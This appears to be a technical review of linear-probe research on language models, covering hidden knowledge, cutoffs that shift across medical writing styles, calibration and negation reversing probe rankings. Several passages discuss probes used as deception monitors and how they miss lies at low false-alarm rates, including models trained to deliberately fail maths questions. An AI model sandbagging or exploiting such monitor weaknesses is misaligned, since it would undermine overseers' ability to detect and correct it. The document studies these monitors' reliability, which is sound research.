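Other studies compare a probe with the answer a model gives, which can make knowledge look hidden when only a cutoff is wrong. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and a single change had made the other half invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was 50% accurate, while a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964.

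The model's output also contained most of this information. The difference between its output scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was always above zero, so the model always gave the same answer. Replacing the zero cutoff with one that the researchers fitted on arguments with other logical structures raised accuracy to 81%.

K avoids this mistake because it ranks the output probabilities as well as the probe scores. But the remaining gap may not usually be large. Villuri and colleagues found that the probe's AUROC was higher than the output's by 0.076 for the 0.6B model and by only 0.008 for an 8B model. Their prompts contained all the necessary facts, whereas Gekhman and colleagues asked models to recall obscure ones, so the two results are compatible if hidden knowledge is mostly a problem of recall.

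### Which wrong answers the right ones must beat

K depends heavily on the wrong answers in the test. If the Volvo question had only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" as wrong answers, P(True) would have a K of 4/4, the same as the probe. Adding four absurd answers to the original six, each with a score near zero, would raise P(True)'s K from 5/8 to 13/16, or 81%, without making it any better at separating Volvo from BMW.

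Gekhman and colleagues drew the wrong answers from the models' own samples because randomly chosen names would mostly be too easy to reject. This has side effects, because K counts each distinct answer once, however often the model produces it. "BMW", which has a 76% chance of being generated, counts as much as "Stellantis", and three of the four wrong answers are versions of the same mistake, each counted separately.

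The way the test's answers are collected also puts the probability of generating an answer at a disadvantage as a score. The wrong answers are in the test because the model generated them, while the dataset's answer is often there only because someone added it. This score will therefore tend to rank the added answer low. P(True) is less directly affected, so it is a fairer comparison for the probe.

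Wrong answers can also be recognisable by their form. *Inside-Out* compared the probe only with output probabilities, but other studies show that a surface-feature baseline is also useful. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe chose among four sampled answers to each of 39 questions and was right 34 times, where random choice would average 23. A selector that used only features such as length and the presence of a final-answer line was right 35 times. Most sets included an answer with no readable result, and avoiding that answer was often enough to choose a correct one.

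Villuri and colleagues found the same problem when models wrote their own conclusions. For a 4B model, ten visible features of the text predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. Many of the wrong conclusions were fragments. Fragments are less likely among answers that are only a name, so this result doesn't account for the gap in K.

A puzzle by Villuri and colleagues removes these clues completely. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model judges whether a proposed final position is correct. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path, so a classifier that sees only the position scores 0.500. On short paths, the 0.6B model's output had an AUROC of 0.587, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.704. Here the activations contained information that the output ranking lacked, and the wording of the wrong answers can't explain the gap.

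### One wrong label

A single labelling error can change K* from 1 to 0. Suppose the judge had marked "Volvo Buses" as wrong. "Volvo" would then be the only answer marked right, and the probe ranks it below "Volvo Buses" but above the other four. K would fall from 1 to 4/5 and K* to 0. If the judge had instead marked "Stellantis" as right, K would fall to 6/9 and K* again to 0.

Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of the judge's labels by hand. The judge was more than 99% accurate overall, but this is weak evidence of its reliability because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. Of the answers it accepted as right, an estimated 91% were right for questions about manufacturers and 100% for questions about record labels. For questions about spouses, the researchers estimated 130 errors among roughly 315,000 answers. These errors could affect up to about one question in ten,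 if each concerns a different question.

Because of this sensitivity, they use K as their main measure. But random labelling errors are unlikely to have created the probe's lead in K*. An error can remove a question's K* of 1 only if the score had ranked that question's answers perfectly, so such errors lower K* more for the better score.

### The labels that only the probe received

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions from the same four topics as the test, each with one right and one wrong answer. They removed questions that overlapped with the test so that the probe could not memorise the answers. The probe could still learn what a right answer to this kind of question looks like in the activations, while the output scores received no training.

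Liu and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on right answers, its output probabilities outscored a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. A fairer test of hidden knowledge would compare the probe with a P(True) score trained on the same labels.

Putting a few examples in the prompt may do little to improve a measure based on ranking. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, four worked examples raised the small model's accuracy from 50% to 82%, but almost entirely by moving the cutoff. The AUROC of its output, which measures ranking, rose only from 0.880 to 0.893.

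Labels can also make a probe depend on the kind of text it was trained on. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a probe trained on matched true and false statements that reached an AUROC of 0.947 on similar held-out statements. The same probe detected invented citations no better than a probe trained without labels. *Inside-Out* does not test its probe on a topic left out of training, so its K may not carry over to other kinds of fact.

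The choice of training pairs also affects what the probe learns. Gekhman and colleagues used questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding, and took that answer as the right one. For the wrong answer, they sampled the model with a setting that makes unusual answers more common. They reasoned that training on a mix of questions the model can and can't answer might teach the probe to tell those questions apart, which would not help it choose between answers to the same question. But in their pairs the right answer is usually also the one the model is more likely to give, so the probe could learn to detect how likely an answer is instead of whether it is correct.

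### Does ranking well amount to knowing?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, separated preference from correctness by training probes only on pairs of wrong answers. In each pair, the label marked the answer to which the model assigned more probability in a multiple-choice prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, such a probe still picked the right answer to 78% of new questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Picking the answer with the highest average log probability per token, which gives the same ranking as the length-adjusted score in the Volvo table, was correct only 50% of the time.

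A probe can therefore rank answers much better than one output score without having found anything hidden, because it may be tracking a preference that another output score would show. This makes P(True) the essential comparison in *Inside-Out*, and the probe did beat it. A different prompt might still produce a better ranking.

Yu and colleagues also trained probes on right–wrong pairs with ordinary correctness labels. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the probes beat the average log probability when the model preferred the right answer in the training pairs, and did worse than it when the model preferred the wrong one. The pairs used in *Inside-Out* are probably closer to those where the model preferred the right answer. But its probe can't simply be following the probability of generation, because it sometimes ranked an answer first that the model had never generated in 1,000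 attempts.

Another way to test for knowledge is to check whether the fact was in the training data. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. On four-option questions about things named exactly once in that data, the 7B model was right 54% of the time. *LUMOS* contrasts this with a probe result of 84%, but the 84% is the probe's average score for right answers. A probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same result.

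*LUMOS* also includes a proper ranking test, in which a classifier scores all four options and picks the highest. On the same rare facts, the classifier was right 76% of the time for the 7B model, 22 points above the model's own answers. For the 32B model, the gap was only 11 points, with the classifier at 79% and the model's own answers at 68%. This supports the existence of hidden knowledge, although the classifier again received labels and the model did not.

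The same classifier also did well on facts the models could not have learned. Ye and colleagues used RealTime QA, an existing set of news questions, and Wikipedia articles on current events to gather questions about events after the models' release. They removed any question that a model could answer without seeing the options. On the Wikipedia questions, the classifier chose correctly 49% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing. On RealTime QA, it was right only 28% to 41% of the time. Some right options must have been recognisable without knowledge of the event, perhaps because they were more plausible or worded differently. Such differences can also raise K above 50%.

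It is also unclear whether the ranking depends on the particular model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as those on the model's own, partly because the models tended to get the same questions right. On questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Computing K with a probe on a different model could similarly show how much of the ranking comes from clues that any model can find in the answers.

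Gekhman and colleagues argue that ranking all the answers to a question is better evidence of knowledge than classifying single statements, since a model can recognise that one answer is wrong without knowing the right one. They acknowledge that knowing a fact may also require knowing related ones. For example, a model that knows Paris is the capital of France should also know that it is a city in France. K checks each fact separately, so a probe could score perfectly on the first and fail on the second.

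## Medical answers in four writing styles: how rankings and cutoffs transfer

Computing K requires several answers to the same question, but someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually gets only one. To judge that answer alone, a probe needs a cutoff that still works on new text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, by Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, tests both rankings and cutoffs on medical answers that vary in style but not in facts.

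### One fact in four styles

Mishra and colleagues drew 500 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its right answer and one of its three wrong options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every question and answer in four styles, which gave 500 × 4 × 2 = 4,000 texts. One question became:

- Textbook: "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?"
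- Patient: "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?"
- Clinical note: "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"
- Colloquial: "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol"

The instructions to Claude included an example of a wrong answer that stayed wrong, because otherwise it corrected the medicine while changing the style.

The researchers put each text into a prompt that asked whether the answer was medically correct. They trained a logistic regression on the textbook versions of 400 facts, then tested it on the other 100 facts in all four styles, with 200 texts per style. They did this for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

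Most transfer studies change topic, format, style and the source of the wrong answers at once. Here the same 100 facts appear in every style, so a lower AUROC on clinical notes can't come from harder facts or more plausible wrong answers.

The rewriting may have changed more than the style, even though the answers are matched on the fact. As a check, Gemini 3 Flash rewrote 100 of the facts, and the average fall in AUROC was 0.079, compared with 0.095 for Claude's versions. Two other models judged whether the wrong answers had kept their meaning. At the stricter of two thresholds, one flagged 40% of the rewritten wrong answers in the test set and the other flagged only one answer. But removing the flagged facts never changed the average fall by more than 0.0023.

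### How well the ranking carried over

The mean AUROC on textbook answers was 0.775. It fell by these amounts when one thing changed:

| Change | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Dataset, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Dataset, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

For the first row, Mishra and colleagues trained on seven specialties and tested on eight others, using 351 questions with known specialties. MMLU-medical consists of the medical subjects in MMLU, and MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

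They conclude that the truth direction is largely robust to style and that changing to MedMCQA lowers AUROC about twice as much as changing style. However, they chose the layer differently in the two comparisons. For each style, they used the layer with the best AUROC on that style's test set, but for MedMCQA they kept the layer that was best on textbook answers. If the layer is chosen on textbook answers alone, as it would have to be for a user without labelled answers in the new style, the fall across styles is 0.160, which is much closer to the 0.21 fall on MedMCQA.

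Part of the fall from 0.775 to 0.561 on MedMCQA could also come from losing clues that Claude added in its rewriting. Claude tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, so word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on its texts, but only 0.52 on MedMCQA's original answers. A probe trained and tested on MedQA's original options scored only 0.653.

Two further tests fit this explanation. The AUROC was 0.559 when Claude rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as longer case descriptions but left the answers alone, and 0.727 when it rewrote the answers too. In the main test, the MedMCQA answers kept their original wording, which weakens Mishra and colleagues' argument that, because the same procedure produced all the inputs, answer length does not affect their comparisons. They attribute the fall to how the exam questions were constructed, probably the wrong options, but their data can't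 separate that from the missing clues.

### How far the cutoff moved

A probe's cutoff can be judged by its sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Youden's cutoff is the one that maximises

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so Youden's cutoff is also the most accurate one. Mishra and colleagues found it on the test answers themselves, and acknowledge that the resulting accuracy is a ceiling. These are averages over the four models:

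| Style | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at Youden's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 70% | 73% |
| Patient | 0.728 | 64% | 68% |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 62% | 67% |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 57% | 62% |

The AUROCs in this table give an average drop of 0.090. The reported 0.095 is consistent with a second extraction of the activations, in which the textbook average was 0.780.

For Llama-3-8B, Youden's cutoff was 0.64 on textbook answers, 0.97 on patient answers, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial answers. Before the logistic formula is applied, these cutoffs correspond to w·x + b values of about 0.6, about 3.5, at least 5.3 and about −3.2. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style preserves the ranking but changes the scale of the scores.

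The reported accuracy figures support a weaker claim. From textbook to clinical notes, accuracy falls by 14 points with a cutoff of 0.5 and by 11 points with the best cutoff for each style. Most of the loss therefore comes from a worse ranking, and changing the cutoff would not recover it.

The range from 0.04 to 1.00 also exaggerates how far the scores moved. The number of answers Llama's probe accepts at 0.5, which follows from its accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of accepted answers that are right), is more informative:

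| Style | Right answers accepted, of 100 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | Youden's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 74 | 26 | 0.64 |
| Patient | 51 | 22 | 0.97 |
| Colloquial | 45 | 19 | 0.04 |
| Clinical note | 84 | 65 | 1.00 |

The scores do shift between styles, since the probe accepts 149 of 200 clinical notes but only 64 colloquial answers. On patient answers, however, it accepts too few even at 0.5, and Youden's cutoff of 0.97 is stricter. Moving from 0.5 to 0.97 rejects 15 more wrong answers and nine more right ones, so Youden's cutoff is "best" by a net gain of six texts out of 200. Each row also uses the layer that ranked that style best, so the rows may come from different probes, each with its own w and b.

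The same writing style can affect different models' scores differently. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe on Gemma-3-4B accepts 15 of the 200 clinical notes, while the probe on Qwen2.5-7B accepts 158. Their accuracies are similar (53.5% and 54%), but the Gemma probe rejects nearly all the right answers, while the Qwen probe accepts most of the wrong ones. Knowing that a text is a clinical note is therefore not enough to decide whether to raise or lower the cutoff.

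Classifiers for other tasks have the same problem. The best cutoff for detectors of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026).

### Scores as probabilities

To measure calibration, Mishra and colleagues sorted the probe's outputs into ten bins, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. In each bin they compared the average output with the share of answers that were right. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If 40% of all answers were in the top bin with an average output of 0.95, and only 60% of them were right, that bin would add 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 to the error.

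The mean error was 0.341, so the outputs were useless as probabilities. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135. This method fits a second logistic formula to a small labelled sample,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + C)),

where s is the probe's score. A value of A below 1 makes an overconfident probe less extreme, and C moves the point at which p passes one half. Mishra and colleagues describe their version as having one parameter. If that parameter is the slope A, it can reduce overconfidence but can't correct a score shift.

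Platt scaling leaves every ranking unchanged as long as A is positive. A probe can also be well calibrated without ranking answers well, because one that gave 0.5 to every answer would have a calibration error of zero on these balanced data.

After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style still had a calibration error above 0.05, the usual limit for good calibration. But the final test used only 50 facts, or 100 texts. If the outputs were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly over five bins, chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.09. The reported error of 0.135 is therefore only weak evidence that the scaled probabilities were still miscalibrated.

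### The missing paired accuracy

Every fact in the medical data has a right and a wrong answer written in the same style. Mishra and colleagues use this pairing to split the data and estimate uncertainty, but they don't report how often the right answer scores higher than the wrong one for the same fact, in either the main results or the appendices. Their AUROC pools scores across facts, so only one in 100 of its comparisons is between two answers about the same fact.

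The paper describes one pair in detail. For a question about p-values, Llama's probe scored the wrong answer 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed the scores to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less confident but still in the wrong order. This is a ranking error, although the paper discusses it as a calibration failure. Of the 32 confident errors the paper sorts into types, 11 are of this kind. Those 32 were chosen because they were the most extreme, so the count doesn't show how common reversed pairs are.

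A paired accuracy would help explain why AUROC fell. In the normal model, it depends on the AUROC and on the correlation between partners' scores, which the study doesn't report:

| Correlation between partners | Paired accuracy, textbook | Paired accuracy, clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 86% |

If the correlation were 0.5 in both styles, paired accuracy would have dropped from 86% to 68%, and the probe would have lost much of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the correlation had risen from 0.5 to 0.9, paired accuracy would have stayed at 86%, and larger pair offsets would explain the entire fall. With 100 pairs, the standard error is under 5 points, small enough to tell these cases apart.

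The calculation needs only the scores already used for the AUROC. It should include the same figure for word count as a baseline. Because each fact appears in every style, one could also subtract an answer's textbook score from its clinical-note score at the same layer to measure directly how much the style shifts the scores of right and wrong answers.

### Do truth probes break when the wording changes?

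A year earlier, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, inverted word order and translation into French and Spanish, and trained over 2,000 probes on ten models. On simple statements, the AUROC of probes on Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher but fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. The decline was steepest for the largest model they compared, a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

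The study measured how unusual a text is by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Larger drops in AUROC generally came with higher perplexity, but translation reduced AUROC sharply without raising perplexity much.

Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on text with the same alteration, so a low AUROC means that even a probe trained on the altered text could not separate true from false. Mishra and colleagues kept the textbook probe and changed only the style of the test text. Their probe can fail even when the new style contains a clear truth signal, if that signal lies along a different direction.

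The medical study also includes a version of the earlier test, in an appendix where each style has its own probe:

| Style | Mean perplexity | AUROC, textbook probe | AUROC, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Colloquial | 51.6 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Clinical note | 62.0 | 0.631 | 0.684 |

A new probe removes the loss completely on patient answers but recovers only about a third of it on clinical notes, so most of the loss on clinical notes is the kind that Haller and colleagues describe. Their main finding, that true statements are harder to separate from false ones in more unusual text, therefore also holds for the two medical styles least like a textbook.

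The studies' conclusions disagree more than their data do. Haller and colleagues did not test natural rewording, which they considered hard to automate without changing the meaning, so none of their results contradicts the good separation of patient answers. "Largely robust" is a generous description of the medical results, because an AUROC of 0.775 is only 0.275 above chance and changing to clinical notes removes about half of that.

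### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Someone who uses a probe to monitor a chatbot's answers one at a time can choose a cutoff by deciding what false alarm rate is acceptable. To allow 1%, they score a large set of harmless texts and set the cutoff so that 1% of them trigger an alarm. They then report the share of bad texts that trigger an alarm at that cutoff.

In the normal model with equal spread, an AUROC of Φ(z) gives a detection rate of Φ(√2·z − t), where t is 1.28 for 10% false alarms and 2.33 for 1%:

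| AUROC | Detected at 10% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.561 (medical probe, MedMCQA) | 14% | 2% |
| 0.775 (medical probe, textbook) | 42% | 10% |
| 0.873 | 63% | 24% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 medical answers are wrong. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the textbook probe would flag 21 of them along with 95 correct answers, so fewer than one in five flagged answers would be wrong.

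The last row's prediction of 63% is close to a real result. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On health questions, a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.873 and caught 65% of these inventions at 10% false alarms. They consider even their best probes, which caught about 70% on long answers, too unreliable for production use. The cutoff that gave 10% false alarms was set on the test data itself, so the result doesn't show whether a cutoff chosen on other data would keep that rate.

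*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) set its cutoff on separate text and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The published method averages the token scores in each response and sets the cutoff so that 1% of responses score above it, but the code set it so that 1% of individual tokens did. With the cutoff computed as described, detection fell to 73.2%.

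Short responses could cause this. If 98 harmless responses have 100 tokens each and two have five, the short ones contain 0.1% of the tokens but make up 2% of the responses. A cutoff based on tokens could flag both short responses, which would double the false-alarm rate from the intended 1% to 2% and also raise detection.

Cooney and colleagues tested their own version of the probe on two kinds of lies, with the cutoff set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. When a prompt told the model to lie, the median AUROC was 0.91 and the median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.85. For models they had trained to hide a behaviour, such as deliberately failing maths questions, the medians were 0.75 and 0.52.

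The strict limit on false alarms may explain most of the low balanced accuracy of 0.52. In the normal model, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best cutoff, but only 0.54 at a cutoff that gives 1% false alarms, because that cutoff catches only 9% of the lies. Reporting the false-alarm rate on the new data would show whether the cutoff failed to transfer.

### Resetting the cutoff on local data

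*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, warns that a cutoff set on curated harmless prompts may give a very different false-alarm rate on real users' messages. One remedy is to reset the cutoff on text from the setting where the probe will be used. For a medical truth probe, this requires only answers that doctors have confirmed as correct, because the false-alarm rate is calculated from correct answers alone.

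Setting a cutoff for a low false-alarm rate takes many confirmed answers. With 100, the cutoff for a 1% rate depends on the single lowest score, and there is a 13% chance that the actual rate is above 2%. With 1,000, that chance is below 1%. Each style needs its own sample, and each model may too, since results for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B moved in opposite directions on clinical notes. If the users or the model change, the cutoff has to be set again from new samples.

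Resetting the cutoff can't improve the ranking. Even the best cutoff would raise average accuracy on clinical notes only from 57% to 62%. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) shows the same limit for probes that detect harmful requests. Their AUROC was above 0.99 on their original kind of data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on matched harmful and harmless requests. Resetting the cutoff using labelled matched pairs still left an error of 23% to 33%.

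Someone who has labelled both right and wrong local answers can also use them to retrain the direction. When Mishra and colleagues trained on all four styles together, using the same number of facts, the average AUROC on clinical notes rose from 0.631 to 0.663, while the textbook score fell from 0.780 to 0.763.

### Building a partner at test time

The other option is to generate a matched statement for each answer and compare the two scores. Mishra and colleagues generated similar pairs to build a test set from questions on Reddit. For each pair, Claude extracted a correct claim from a doctor's reply and made it false by negating it or by swapping one drug, organ, diagnosis, direction or number. The two versions could differ in length by at most two words. Of 100 pairs, 84 passed a check by two other models, and the whole process cost less than $0.50.

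They knew from the doctor's reply which claim was correct, but a monitor doesn't have that information. If an answer names the wrong drug, swapping in another will usually produce a second wrong answer. If the two wrong answers score the same on average, and an answer passes by outscoring its alternative, then in the normal model a probe with 92% paired accuracy would catch 50% of wrong answers and flag 8% of right ones. If an answer had to outscore three wrong alternatives, the probe would catch 75% of wrong answers and flag 18% of right ones. The real results would probably be worse, because a model's own wrong answer is likely to look more plausible than the alternatives.

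Cleanly negating the answer ensures that exactly one of the two versions is true, but the negation itself can reverse a probe's ranking. Adding "Yes" and "No" to a question about the answer also produces opposite claims, but removing the effect of those two words, as in Contrast-Consistent Search, reintroduces a cutoff.

Generating partners also makes the monitor slower and increases the compute it needs. A probe alone needs little compute because it uses activations the model has already computed, but each partner requires a call to a language model and another pass through the model under test. A long medical answer may contain dozens of claims, each needing its own partner. A second model reliable enough to confirm that every partner is false could probably check the original answer directly.

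## Negated statements and a lying game: when the ranking reverses

Inserting "not" into a true statement makes it false, so a probe that measures truth should then give it a lower score. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this in 2023 by rebuilding the probes from an earlier study by Azaria and Mitchell. These probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, and they read activations from Meta's LLaMA 30B. Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on two datasets, one of facts and one of statements about companies, using both the original statements and negated versions. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had been trained only on affirmative statements from the other datasets.

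| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 72% | 56% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 77% | 46% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 74% | 43% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%, and five of the six results are below that. The probe's ranking was at fault, not just the cutoff, because a probe that ranks statements perfectly is right about half the time even at the worst cutoff. An accuracy of 37% means that false statements passed the cutoff more often than true ones, and a test without a cutoff would have the same problem with the ranking.

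In a second test, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated company statements to the training data. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general. The partial memorising described earlier may also have lowered accuracy, since a high score for "The earth orbits the sun" tends to carry over to its negation.

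### Likely statements that are false

The other feature could be how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark made negated copies of their city and Spanish vocabulary statements, using the template "The city of [city] is not in [country]" for the cities. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France the highest probability of any country, although France makes the sentence false.

The table shows how truth correlates with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement. The last column gives the AUROC for scoring statements by log probability alone, assuming that the log probabilities of true and false statements are normally distributed with equal spread.

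| Statements | Correlation with truth | AUROC of likelihood alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Negated Spanish vocabulary | −0.89 | below 0.01 |

On affirmative statements, this scorer would look like an excellent truth probe. Only the negated statements reveal that it ranks by something else.

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on ordinary text that ended in the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on some datasets, such as the Spanish vocabulary one, but did worse than chance on others, especially where likely statements tend to be false. A probe that does well on both affirmative and negated statements therefore can't be detecting only likelihood.

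They suggest "close association" as another possible feature. A model might represent that Beijing and China belong together, whether the sentence says Beijing is or is not in China.

### A direction that flips with polarity

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure on negated statements with two directions. To cover both polarities, they add a term to the earlier formula for affirmative statements:

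x ≈ μ + τG + τpP,

where τ is again +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both polarities. P does the same for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones. Likelihood and close association behave roughly like P.

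Bürger and colleagues estimated G and P from LLaMA3-8B's activations by least squares and tested them on topics left out of the fitting. The AUROC along G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while the AUROC along P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

A probe with direction w reads G with weight g = w·G and P with weight h = w·P, so its score is

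w·μ + τg + τph.

Suppose that g = 1 and h = 2, and that w·μ is 0 for all four of these statements:

| Statement | τ | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq." | +1 | +1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| "The city of Baghdad is in China." | −1 | +1 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| "The city of Baghdad is not in China." | +1 | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| "The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq." | −1 | −1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |

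In the affirmative pair, the true statement scores 2(g + h) = 6 more than the false one. In the negated pair, the difference is 2(g − h) = −2, so the probe scores the false statement higher. If each statement is instead paired with its own negation, the difference is 2g = 2, so the probe scores the true statement higher whether it is the affirmative or the negated one. The h term cancels because τp is the same for a statement and its negation.

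### How the choice of pairs hides the fault

Real scores contain noise. With independent noise of standard deviation 1 on each score, as in the earlier normal model, the probe's paired accuracy would be:

- almost 100% on affirmative pairs
- 92% on statements paired with their own negations
- 8% on negated pairs

A researcher who used either of the first two kinds of pair would conclude that the probe works well. One who used equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs would get 54% and might conclude that the probe had learned almost nothing, although it orders nearly every pair of one kind correctly and nearly every pair of the other incorrectly. Researchers can see this reversal only if they score the two kinds separately.

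The word "not" can also shift a probe's score by itself, whether the statement is true or false. Bürger and colleagues allow for this by computing μ separately for affirmative and negated statements. The same shift can be written as a separate polarity term, pQ, which the probe reads with weight k = w·Q. The differences then become:

| True statement | False statement | Difference | k = 0 | k = 3 |
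|---|---|---|---|---|
| in Iraq | in China | 2(g + h) | 6 | 6 |
| not in China | not in Iraq | 2(g − h) | −2 | −2 |
| in Iraq | not in Iraq | 2(g + k) | 2 | 8 |
| not in China | in China | 2(g − k) | 2 | −4 |

The polarity term cancels when both statements have the same polarity. When a statement is paired with its negation, a large k makes the probe score the affirmative statement higher every time. Paired accuracy is then about 50% if the affirmative statement is true in half the pairs, and about 100% if it is true in all of them.

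Levinstein and Herrmann saw this preference when they trained Contrast-Consistent Search on statements and their negations. Accuracy was only 50–57%. One probe's output averaged 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones. They had subtracted each group's average activation, which sets k to zero for a linear probe, but this probe had a hidden layer and could still detect the negation.

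### Training on both polarities

The model also explains why a probe acquires a large h. When all the training statements are affirmative, the difference in means is

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2(G + P).

The training data doesn't separate G from P, so the probe contains both. Training on negated statements alone gives 2(G − P). With equal numbers of true and false statements of each polarity, P cancels, leaving 2G. In that case, h is zero if G and P are at right angles.

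Whether a probe trained on affirmative statements reverses on negated ones depends on the lengths of G and P. The dot product of the two directions is

(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

If P is longer than G, the dot product is negative and the probe ranks negated statements in the wrong order. If G and P have the same length, the probe is at chance on them.

Marks and Tegmark saw all these cases in a single model, LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite to the one that separates true from false negated city statements. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and in still later layers they align. In terms of G and P, the model first represents something like close association, and a feature closer to truth becomes stronger in deeper layers.

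Larger models also seem to have a relatively stronger G. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated statements about the same topic. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success:

| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
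| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues argue from this that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed because of the model, and that simple probes are good enough when the model represents truth consistently. The trend supports them, but an AUROC of 0.5 is a low threshold for success. A probe that scored 0.55 on negated statements would count as a success even if it scored 0.99 on affirmative ones.

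Training on both polarities is a more direct solution. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the negated city statements improved transfer to other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated Spanish vocabulary. Combining "larger than" with "smaller than" statements also helped, even on datasets with a very different structure. On LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on the combined comparisons were over 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary.

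They also tested whether the new directions have more influence on LLaMA-2-13B's answers. They added each probe direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". An effect of 1 means it moved as far as it would for a true statement. For the difference in means, the effect rose from 0.77 to 0.85 when the training data included negated statements about cities. But it fell from 0.71 to 0.26 when "smaller than" statements were added to "larger than" ones, although these probes had become more accurate. A direction that ranks statements better therefore doesn't always have more effect on the model's answers.

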